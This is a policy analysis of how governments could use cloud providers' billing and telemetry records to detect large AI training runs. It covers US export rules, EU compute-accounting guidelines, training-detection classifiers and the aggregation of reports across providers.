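In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers (Executive Order 13984), because foreign hackers had been renting American servers. Executive Order 14110 extended this policy to AI training in October 2023. BIS combined the two in January 2024 in a proposed rule on malicious cyber activity, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*.

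The proposal would have worked in four steps:

1. **Identify foreign customers.** Each US provider would need a written programme for finding out whether a customer or its beneficial owners were foreign. It would collect and verify details such as the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses.
2. **Report large training runs.** A provider would have 15 days to file a report once it knew that a foreign customer's transaction had resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the dates of the run and the type of chip.
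3. **Certify every year.** The provider would confirm to the Commerce Department each year that its identification programme met the rule.
4. **Answer for resellers.** The provider would have to ensure that foreign resellers of its service identified their own customers. It would also pass on their reports of large training runs, and drop resellers that did not comply.

The 15-day deadline was short enough to aid deterrence. A 90-day training run would still be under way when the report arrived, so an authority could question the developer before it released the model. The duty to answer for resellers would also have helped where a provider's records name only the company that rented the chips, not the developer that used them.

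The trigger was weaker because a provider had to file only if it knew what the transaction could lead to, and a customer that wanted to avoid a report could say little about its plans. The proposal also left the technical definition of a large model for later. A trigger based on chip-hours would have been easier to apply, because a billing system can count chip-hours without anyone judging what a future model might do.

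### The September 2024 proposal

In September 2024 BIS proposed a second rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. It would apply to American developers and to the owners of large computing clusters. They would notify BIS every quarter if they had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster with fast internal connections that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or if they planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send them questions, including about safety tests and security.

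The reports BIS proposed were self-reports. A cloud provider with a large enough cluster would have declared the cluster, but would not have had to routinely list what each customer did there.

The two thresholds were also mismatched, because a developer could have trained a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster too small for its owner to have to report. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, or 50,000 at 8-bit precision, but 32,000 H100s are enough to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days.

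BIS had finalised neither proposal when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the September 2024 proposal and the AI training reports in the January 2024 proposal. Executive Order 13984 remained in force, so BIS still had a basis for making providers identify foreign customers. But neither proposal appears to have become a final rule since, so neither appears to be binding.

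### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could still get round the chip controls by renting access to chips. The National Law Review (2026) reports that demand for chips rose in nearby countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

BIS tried to close this route with 15 CFR 744.24, which is part of the same rule as the monthly chip reports. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from certain countries. These include China, Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other places under a US arms embargo. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

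This limit equals about 750 H100s, a small cluster by frontier standards that would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Because TPP measures speed, the threshold also does not depend on how long a customer rents the chips. As written, it would apply to a Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a week but not to one that rents 700 for a year, although the second does far more computing.

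An operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because the rule adds up the compute at "linked data centers". These are sites connected, physically or digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. Two linked sites that each offer a Chinese company 400 H100s together exceed the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule is unclear about whether an operator must also add up the access it gives to separate restricted customers. If not, a data centre could provide ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without exceeding the threshold.

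The licence requirement can also apply to chips that stay where they are. Suppose a data centre in Singapore imported its chips lawfully to serve local firms and later takes on a large Chinese customer. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this. Overseas data centres run by American companies are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

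Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to these companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says that applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume", but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP.

The rule makes one exception, for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as an online shop's recommendations. To qualify, the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. These reports describe how customers use compute, but they cover the customers least likely to be training a frontier model.

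### Asking about the customer's customers

To show that it has no "knowledge" of a forbidden use, a chip seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary or spin-off.

The seller may need to know what the customer does as well as who owns it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the rule also applies if a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a company from a listed country, takes part in the training or supplies it with models. Suppose a server builder sells to a Malaysian data centre, which rents chips to a Singaporean AI firm, which trains a model for a Chinese client. The server builder is expected to learn enough about the AI firm and its client to decide whether it needs a licence. The data centre may have to rewrite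 its contracts to get this information.

If the data centre's operator can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller must then resolve the doubt before shipping or obtain a licence. The operator has a reason to cooperate that is missing from the ordinary cloud market, because it wants the chips and the seller can't safely deliver them without an answer. Similarly, the Chilean baker couldn't claim a tax credit without the mill's invoice. The pressure weakens after delivery, when the seller can withhold only the next order, although the operator must itself still obtain a licence if the use changes.

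According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks. Exporters must be able to produce these records, but section 744.24 does not require regular reports of every customer's chip-hours. BIS will learn about some restricted customers from licence applications. But if a data centre in Malaysia rents 100,000 chips to a German company that works only for European clients, BIS gets no routine record under the section of how long the company used the chips or what it trained.

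The provision doesn't cover data centres in the United States. The National Law Review notes that chips installed there have not been exported, and that BIS wrote the rule for data centres abroad. A Chinese company that rents American chips in Ohio therefore doesn't trigger it, though other US restrictions may apply.

BIS took a similar approach in an earlier rule on chip sales to China. A condition in the Federal Register (2026) requires the recipient of the chips to screen its customers rigorously and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS again relies on a company to check its customers and does not ask for regular reports on how they use the chips.

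### The dispute over legal authority

BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The Remote Access Security Act would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences for it and penalise breaches. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored a Senate version. It had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. If the Senate doesn't pass the House bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

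WilmerHale points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. BIS now describes the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls". Its argument is probably strongest for new shipments, since BIS already controls exports of the chips and can make a licence depend on how the buyer will use them. The argument is harder to apply to a data centre that imported its chips lawfully and has since changed only its customers.

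BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. It reads a 2023 rule as requiring a licence for chips sent to a data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the compute. It tells companies that broke this requirement to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about these earlier rentals "contestable".

Even if BIS wins this dispute, its power over exports would be a poor basis for requiring reports on American customers in American data centres. A legislature that wants those reports would probably have to pass a separate law.

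### Customer privacy

Customers trust cloud providers with valuable code and data. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed so that even the provider can't see what the customer is processing. Egan and Heim expect strong resistance from the industry to any rule that seriously affects this privacy. They compare the issue to the 2016 dispute in which the FBI wanted Apple's help to unlock an attacker's phone.

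They reply that the provider doesn't need to look at code or data. Training a model tends to need a different arrangement of chips than running a finished one, so the provider's existing records offer some clues to what the customer is doing.

This answers the objection about code and data, but a report can be sensitive even if it contains neither. The checks that Egan and Heim list would collect the home addresses and birth dates of a company's owners. A sudden rise in chip-hours could reveal that a developer has begun training its next model, which its competitors would like to know. The provider already has that information and may be a competitor itself, as Google is to Anthropic, but a government copy could also leak. A legislature could reduce this risk by protecting the reports as strictly as tax returns and requiring only the information the authority needs to match them.

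Egan and Heim acknowledge that providers can't easily verify a customer's stated purpose without access to code and data. A developer could therefore still describe training as some other kind of work.

### Cost

Compliance has been expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They argue that a compute scheme would be much cheaper because it would cover few customers, and because the providers able to serve them are mostly large companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The customers could also afford the checks, since training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million.

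The number of customers may not stay small, because a fixed threshold covers more models as training compute grows. Egan and Heim therefore want the government to review the threshold regularly.

Cost also depends heavily on what the provider has to find out. Sending the authority a total that the billing system has already calculated should be cheap. Investigating who owns a customer takes longer, and investigating the customer's own customers, as section 744.24 can require, may mean renegotiating every customer's contract. A usage report on a known customer needs little of this work, so the cost of the checks banks run on their customers is probably a poor guide to the cost of such a report.

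The government would also need staff. The US office that receives banks' reports had a 2024 budget of $229 million, including funding for 350 staff. A compute authority would deal with far fewer companies, so it should need only a fraction of that, but it would have to pay people who understand both cloud contracts and AI training.

### Business lost to foreign clouds

The remaining objection is that customers will move to providers in countries without such a rule. American companies would lose the business, and the government could no longer monitor the compute. Egan and Heim themselves make this argument against a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They prefer to keep Chinese customers on American chips, where a provider can see how much they use and cut off their access.

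They think that reporting carries less risk than a ban because it would affect only a few customers, who could normally keep their service. Most of the large providers are American, which leaves customers with fewer alternatives, and the government could persuade other countries to adopt the same rules. Another possible reply is that the November 2026 rule applies the reporting duty to chips under US export controls, wherever the data centre is, so a customer doesn't escape it simply by choosing a cloud company in another country.

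The growth of data centres around China suggests that customers will cross borders to get compute. A developer that plans to evade could also pay more abroad to avoid a report. In the earlier example, evasion on unreported chips was worth $30 million on average before the extra cost of using them. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, so the developer could pay a foreign provider up to 43 cents more per chip-hour, or 21% above a normal price of $2, and still gain from evading.

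A developer that intends to declare its model has much less reason to switch providers, since the authority would learn most of what is in the report anyway. A foreign developer, however, may have no duty to declare anything to the US government. A French company, for example, may choose a French provider to keep its plans from American officials. The January 2024 proposal would have applied only to foreign customers, so it would have put the providers' foreign business most at risk.

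### Reports on domestic customers

No US federal rule appears to require cloud providers to report how much compute their American customers use. EU and US state laws with compute thresholds rely on self-reports, and Malaysia's planned disclosures would not cover each customer's use. Some other country may require usage reports under a general law on cloud services or data security.

The table shows what would happen if both 2024 proposals were in force alongside section 744.24. In each case, the customer rents 32,000 H100s for 90 days and trains a model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. The provider understands what the customer is doing, and the cluster contains no other chips.

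| Customer and location | January 2024 proposal | September 2024 proposal | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texan start-up, renting in Ohio from a US provider | No report | Start-up reports its own run | No licence needed |
| French company, renting in Ohio from a US provider | Provider reports the run | No report | No licence needed |
| Chinese company, renting in Ohio from a US provider | Provider reports the run | No report | No licence needed |
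| Chinese company, renting in Malaysia from a Malaysian provider | No report | No report | Licence needed |

Even with all three measures, the only report on the Texan start-up's training run would come from the start-up itself. Yet this is the customer a US authority could most easily question and fine. Congress could fill the gap by extending the January 2024 report to customers of every nationality and requiring it above a set amount of compute, instead of when the provider knows of the customer's plans. The provider could then file the report without finding out where the customer's owners live or what the customer intends to train.

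## Estimating training compute from billing records

Cloud providers bill in chip-hours, while the laws set their thresholds in FLOP. To convert chip-hours into FLOP, the authority needs a simple formula and an assumption about what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached. For many customers the assumption hardly matters, because their total is far above or far below the threshold. Working out how much of a customer's compute went into one model is much harder.

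### The formula

The amount of compute is:

compute = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which tells developers how to estimate their own training compute, gives the same formula. A cloud provider's bill supplies most of the formula's inputs.

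| Term | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Bill | The chips may be in separate clusters that can't train one model together |
| Active seconds | Hours on the bill | A customer may reserve chips for months and leave some of them idle |
| Peak FLOP per second | Chip type on the bill, plus the manufacturer's specifications | The speed depends on the precision of the numbers |
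| Utilisation | An assumption, or the provider's measurements | It differs between workloads |

An H100 can perform 989 × 10^12 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can therefore perform up to twice as many operations per chip-hour, and this difference won't appear on the bill.

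Utilisation is the other unknown. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples and Heim and colleagues assume 34%, so the 40% used in the earlier examples lies between them. The Commission accepts a developer's estimate if it is accurate to within 30%, and an estimate based on 40% utilisation meets that standard if the true figure is between 28% and 52%. If a customer used all its chips to train one model with 16-bit numbers, the provider's bill could therefore give an estimate about as accurate as the Commission requires from developers.

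Providers should still report the chip type, number of chips and hours, and leave the conversion to the authority. Otherwise, nobody can check the assumptions behind their figures. For example, Heim and colleagues write that 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation, but the formula gives about 38,000 with the 16-bit speed above.

### What a bill can settle

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. If the chips ran at full speed the whole time, they would perform

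989 × 10^12 × 7,776,000 seconds × 10,000 = 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 40% utilisation, the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Even at full utilisation, the customer couldn't have performed 10^26 operations on these chips with 16-bit numbers, so the bill alone rules out a training run above California's threshold. If utilisation was above 13%, the customer passed the EU's threshold of 10^25. Heim and colleagues and the Commission both assume utilisation well above 13%.

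The first conclusion is slightly less secure if the customer used 8-bit numbers. The maximum is then about 1.5 × 10^26, and the customer would have needed 65% utilisation to reach 10^26.

An authority could use the same reasoning to sort customers. If utilisation is between 28% and 52%, performing 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers takes between 54 million and 100 million H100-hours. A customer that used fewer than 54 million is probably below the threshold, and one that used more than 100 million has probably performed enough operations to cross it. The authority would need better utilisation data only for customers in between.

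### Limits on capacity and limits on total work

The US export limit of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) applies to computing capacity, while a compute threshold applies to the total number of operations performed. 758 H100s just exceed the export limit, but at 40% utilisation they would need about 386 days to perform 10^25 operations.

A provider can check a capacity limit when it signs the contract, but it has to add up the customer's use over time to check total computation.

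For very large customers, computing capacity gives an earlier warning than total compute used. A customer with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about three days, long before a monthly report arrived. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate both the rate of computation and the total. A high rate can also draw attention to a customer that does only part of its training with one provider.

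### What providers can see

Heim and colleagues divide providers' data into five levels. The table summarises their findings and adds how each level could help with the estimate.

| Level | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? | Use in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it | Shows whose compute it is |
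| Bill | Type of hardware, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all | Gives the maximum compute |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between computers | Yes | Yes, probably by running more slowly | Helps to distinguish training from other work |
| Node (one computer) | Activity of the chips' cores and memory | Some do | Yes, probably by running more slowly | Gives a better figure for utilisation |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Providers normally can't inspect it | Would show which model the customer trained |

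Billing data are the hardest to falsify because the provider produces them itself. Data from individual computers are easier to disguise, but they let the provider measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Built-in counters record how many instructions each chip executes, and providers can measure how much data moves in and out of memory. Power use is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect count gives only the maximum compute that could have gone into training any one model.

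### How training differs from inference

Running a finished model is called inference. In a forward pass, the model processes an input and produces an output. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The chips then update the parameters and start again.

When thousands of chips train a model together, they regularly stop calculating to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

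The provider can also look for other signs of a frontier training run, which Heim and colleagues expect to keep its chips working at a fairly constant rate, with distinctive patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet.

### How accurate the classifiers are

A classifier is a program that sorts workloads into types, such as training and inference. Heim and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers were 95% accurate at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. Ansari repeats the figure as the accuracy of identifying training, which is a different task. In April 2026, Ansari also found that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their work, but several researchers have since done so.

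*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that identifies training from nine measurements Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in computers with up to eight chips each. The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall, recognising 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other runs.

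Even with a false-alarm rate that low, the classifier can wrongly flag more customers than it correctly flags, because most of a provider's customers don't train large models. If 20 of a provider's 1,000 customers do, the classifier would correctly flag about 20 and wrongly flag about 30 at these rates. The provider could avoid most of the false alarms by first using its bills to exclude customers with too little compute to train a large model. If that left 50 customers, including the 20 that do, it would expect only about one false alarm.

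Classifiers are less reliable when customers disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 kinds of disguise, each time testing the classifier on a kind it had not been trained on. It detected 92.2% of disguised training on average, but less than 90% for five kinds. For the hardest cases, accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single H200 chip and used it to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The most effective of their four disguises mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. A classifier that hadn't seen this disguise detected it 48–88% of the time. Adding a test for the brief drop in power during each update raised the detection rate to at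 least 98%.

LoRA is a poor substitute for the initial training of a frontier model because it changes few parameters. This disguise is therefore a bigger problem for detecting later fine-tuning than for detecting the main training run.

Disguising training also slows it down. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the customer lost between 28% and 69% of its training speed. With the same losses, a run of 10^26 FLOP that normally takes 70 million chip-hours would take between 97 million and 228 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the disguise would cost at least $55 million, more than the $50 million the developer in the earlier example gained by evading. The larger bill would also draw more attention to the customer. But the cost would be lower for a developer that mixed in inference for paying users instead of pointless calculations.

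The provider can also compare a customer's work with what the customer said it would run. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a detector using only recordings of permitted work. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second periods of training, including disguised training, and at most 0.6% of those of permitted work. The test used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by frontier standards.

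Evidence from entire data centres is weaker. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a facility's power-meter readings. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. None of these four studies measured training on a cluster of thousands of chips, so their methods' accuracy on a frontier run is uncertain. A large run may be easier to recognise because its chips work in step, but other jobs running in the same data centre may make it harder.

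### Which compute counts towards a model

Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference wouldn't give the authority the total compute that legally counts towards the threshold, because that total excludes some training and includes some inference.

The EU AI Act counts the cumulative compute used to train a model. The European Commission interprets this as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including initial training (pre-training), fine-tuning and any other work that directly updates the parameters. If a developer starts from an existing model or merges several, the compute used to train those models also counts.

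Synthetic data are training examples that a model has generated. If they aren't publicly accessible, the compute used to generate them counts toward training compute, even for examples that the developer throws away. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100.

Developers may leave out the compute for:

- synthetic data that anyone can access
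- tests of the model, such as safety evaluations
- research that helps only by teaching the staff something, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- training a separate model that scores the main model's answers (a reward model)
- training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from (distillation)
- repeating calculations to save memory

The last exclusion affects estimates based on the chips' own counters. A forward pass takes about a third of the operations in a normal training step. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass because they didn't have room to store its results, the counters will record about a third more operations than count under the law.

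The provider's bill includes failed training runs, which the annex doesn't specifically mention. If a developer abandons the model and learns only what to do differently next time, the run probably falls under the exclusion for research. If the developer continues from a saved copy of the model, the training that produced that copy contributed to the final model and should count.

The annex doesn't name reinforcement learning either. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers, the answers are scored, and the model's parameters are updated to favour the better ones. The updates clearly count as training compute. Generating the answers probably does too, because the model learns from them, but much of that work looks like inference. Rahman and Tajdari's breakdown of their training runs has no category for reinforcement learning, so their 98.2% figure is of little use in estimating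 it.

This problem is likely to grow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that newer training methods rely heavily on inference-like work. Developers also update their models so often that it can be hard to say when one model ends and another begins.

California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. The same model could therefore have a different compute total in California than in the EU, even if both authorities had perfect records.

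### From a customer's bill to a model's total

The table divides up the 21.6 million chip-hours from the first example. The shares are invented, and the compute figures assume 40% utilisation for every activity.

| Activity | Share of chip-hours | Compute (FLOP) | Looks like | Counts towards the EU threshold for the main model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the main model | 25% | 7.7 × 10^24 | Training | Yes |
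| Abandoned first attempt | 20% | 6.2 × 10^24 | Training | Probably not |
| Private synthetic data | 10% | 3.1 × 10^24 | Inference | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5% | 1.5 × 10^24 | Training and inference | Yes, with some doubt about generated answers |
| Training a reward model | 5% | 1.5 × 10^24 | Training | No |
| Training a separate small model | 15% | 4.6 × 10^24 | Training | No |
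| Serving users | 20% | 6.2 × 10^24 | Inference | No |

The customer's total is 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but only 1.2 × 10^25 counts towards the main model, which is still above the EU threshold. If the developer left out the synthetic data, its figure would fall to 9.2 × 10^24 and the model would appear exempt. A classifier might not expose the omission, because generating synthetic data and serving users are both inference.

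An estimate based on the bill can also be too low. Suppose a developer rents enough chips for 5 × 10^24 FLOP and uses them to improve another company's model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The cumulative total is 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, seven times what the bill suggests. According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), the EU's rules apply to a company that modifies someone else's model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would be below it. The authority couldn't tell this from the bill alone, because it would also need to know how much compute the original developer used. A bill may also omit training done with another provider.

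Developers can also estimate compute from the model itself. For many large language models, the Commission gives the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. Erben and colleagues suggest checking whether this method and the hardware method give similar results.

Suppose the developer in the table declares a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 12.8 trillion tokens. The approximation gives 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is correct for pre-training but is only 10% of what the rented chips could have done at full speed. Either the chips ran very inefficiently or the developer used most of them for something else, so the authority would have good reason to ask which.

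The provider's records could help test the developer's answer. If all the inference on the chips was for users, as the developer might claim, a lot of data should have left the cluster for the internet, and providers already measure this traffic. Synthetic data for the developer's own use would normally stay inside the cluster. A developer could send out meaningless data to support a false claim, but it would have to do so while the chips were running, before the authority asked any questions.

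## Reporting lines and combining records across providers

Billing records help an authority only if a rule specifies which customers a provider must report. The *reporting line* is the amount of compute or number of chips at which a provider must report a customer. It should be low enough to catch large training runs but high enough that the authority doesn't receive more reports on ordinary customers than it can handle. Developers can also divide their work among several providers, so the authority must be able to add up the reports from all of them.

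### One sale or a running total

The simplest rule would apply the reporting line to each contract. Egan and Heim note that an order for frontier-scale compute costs tens of millions of dollars and usually goes through the provider's sales team, so the provider knows about it before the work begins. But customers can buy more compute later, and a rule about single contracts would miss a customer whose purchases gradually added up to the line. Egan and Heim avoid this by using running totals, and they suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the line.

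US banks also keep running totals. They must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and since 1987 they have had to add up a customer's transactions over a business day, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. A one-day total would be useless for AI training, which can take months.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a quarter as a possible period for cloud use and 12 months for chip purchases. If the periods are fixed, a customer can exceed the reporting line unreported by spreading its use across two of them. Suppose the line is 54 million H100-hours per calendar year, and a customer rents 32,000 H100s for 45 days on each side of New Year. The customer uses about 69 million H100-hours but only 35 million in each year, so the provider files nothing. A total covering the previous 12 months, updated daily, would pass the line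 about 70 days into the rental.

The reporting line should also account for faster chips. A chip twice as fast as an H100 does the same work in half the hours, so a line set in chip-hours would let more compute go unreported as chips improve. Multiplying the hours by each chip's total processing performance (TPP) would correct for this.

### How far below the compute threshold

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least about 14 million H100-hours, even if the chips work nonstop at full 8-bit speed. A customer that used fewer H100-hours at a provider can't have performed the whole run there.

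The reporting line has to be lower if customers use several providers. If each provider can leave up to L chip-hours unreported, n providers can leave up to n × L. With a line of 1.4 million chip-hours, ten providers would leave less than 14 million unreported, which is too few for 10^26 FLOP.

| Reporting line (H100-hours in 12 months) | Rental cost at $2 an hour | Time for 32,000 H100s to reach it | Most reports possible worldwide, one per customer and provider |
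|---|---|---|---|
| 54 million | $108 million | 70 days | 2,800 |
| 14 million | $28 million | 18 days | 11,000 |
| 1.4 million | $2.8 million | 2 days | 110,000 |

The last column gives an upper limit on the number of reports. It assumes that the world has 17 million H100-equivalents, the top of the range implied by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, and that providers rent all of them around the clock to customers just above the reporting line. The stock of chips has grown since then, but the real number of reports would probably be far lower, because a few developers use a large share of the chips and many companies run their own.

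Egan and Heim expect few customers to be near the reporting line, since most use either very little compute or a lot. If so, lowering the line would add few reports. But they wrote in 2023, and there are probably more large customers now. Before setting the line, an authority could ask providers how many customers they have at each level of use, without asking for the customers' names.

### Firms that stay just below a line

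Spain shows how firms respond to a fixed, publicly known line. In 1995 its tax authority set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with annual revenue above €6 million. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018), in *Under the Radar*, found that firms clustered just below this line to avoid stricter enforcement. The figures below come from their working paper (2015).

Firms on both sides of the line pay the same taxes, file the same information and go through the same computer checks, but those above it face more auditors per firm, and the auditors are better qualified on average. Using data on 285,570 firms from 1995 to 2007, the researchers estimate that firms close to the line reduced their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or 1.6%. That average includes firms that didn't react. Those that did reduced their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%.

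These firms seem to have been avoiding auditors more than taxes. Small firms also paid a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but the researchers found no clustering below the revenue limit for the lower rate. Some of the reduction was probably false reporting, because the firms' declared spending doesn't fit with their simply having produced less.

Clustering was strongest in sectors that sell mainly to other businesses, where sales leave more records. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that auditors and records reinforce each other. This supports the earlier point that a report deters little if nobody follows up on mismatches.

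A published reporting line for compute would probably lead to similar behaviour. However, Spanish firms declared their own revenue, whereas a provider measures its customer's chip-hours, so the customer would have to use less compute with that provider to stay below the line. This is harder when the line is low. A developer that needs 70 million chip-hours might trim its use by 5% to stay below a line of 67 million, but it would have to give up about 80% to stay below 14 million.

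The authority could also require reports on a random sample of customers below the reporting line. Customers who stayed below the line would then be less likely to be reported, but they still could be. Keeping the line secret would be harder, since every provider has to know it.

Spain's threshold also became less selective over time. The number of firms above it rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, mainly because the economy grew, while the unit's staff hardly increased. Training compute has been growing much faster than Spain's economy did, so a compute authority would have to review its threshold more often.

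### Recognising the same customer

To add up reports, the authority has to know when two accounts belong to the same customer. Each provider has its own customer numbers, and providers may write the same company's name differently. The rule should therefore require a common identifier on every report, such as a tax number or the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier that financial firms use. Resellers would have to pass on their customers' identifiers, and each report would name the cluster so that the same compute isn't counted twice.

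An identifier covers one company, but a developer may own several. If three subsidiaries each use 6 million chip-hours, none of them reaches a reporting line of 14 million chip-hours, although the group uses 18 million. The authority should therefore add up the chip-hours used by companies under common control.

Egan and Heim's customer checks count a 25% shareholding as ownership. That threshold would be too low for combining companies' records, because one investment fund may own that much of two competing developers. Providers could still report large shareholders so that the authority could look into who really controls a customer.

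Reports should show each company's use as well as the group's total. GAO found that the rules for combining cash transactions sometimes confused banks, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people did not help them.

The US government has less ownership data than Egan and Heim expected. They hoped that a new federal register of company owners, due to start in January 2024, would help expose shell companies. In March 2025 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects banks' reports, largely dropped the duty to register. Most US-based shell companies are now exempt, according to the law firm Rivkin Radler's note *GAO Highlights Critical Gaps in CTA Interim Final Rule*. State rules on disclosing ownership vary, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has found that the Treasury has taken no steps to fill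 the gaps. A compute authority would probably have to require providers to ask large customers who owns them.

### Who holds the totals

Somebody has to keep the combined total for each customer, and the choice affects what providers learn about each other's business.

| Who adds up the chip-hours | What providers learn about rivals' customers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The authority | Nothing, unless the authority tells them | The government holds data on many customers below the compute threshold |
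| An independent clearing house, which passes on only customers with a large combined total | Nothing, unless it sends them alerts | Another organisation to supervise, and another place where data could leak |
| The providers, by sharing records | Which customers they have in common, and perhaps how much those customers use | Competitors exchange sensitive information |

Avellar and Grunewald favour a platform on which cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. US law lets registered financial institutions share information about suspected money laundering, but doesn't require it. In the year to September 2025, more than 7,200 institutions were registered, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). About 1,690 mentioned the scheme in reports of suspicious activity, and those reports made up 1.4% of all such reports. The others may not have needed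 shared information, but a voluntary scheme seems unlikely to produce a complete total of each large customer's compute use.

Competition law may also make it harder for providers to combine records. Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law can restrict what competitors tell each other, although the government has said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They suggest official guidance, or a law that protects the sharing of compute records. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

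Even this method tells each provider that its customer also rents elsewhere. Google, for example, would want to know how much Anthropic rents from Amazon, and an alert can come close to revealing such an amount. If a provider has supplied 4 million chip-hours and learns that the customer has passed a combined total of 14 million, it can work out that its rivals supplied at least 10 million.

It would be safer for the authority to keep the totals and question the customer directly. It could involve a provider only when it needed more records or wanted the provider to cut off the customer. A clearing house would make sense if a legislature didn't trust the government with data on smaller customers.

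### What bank reports show about scale

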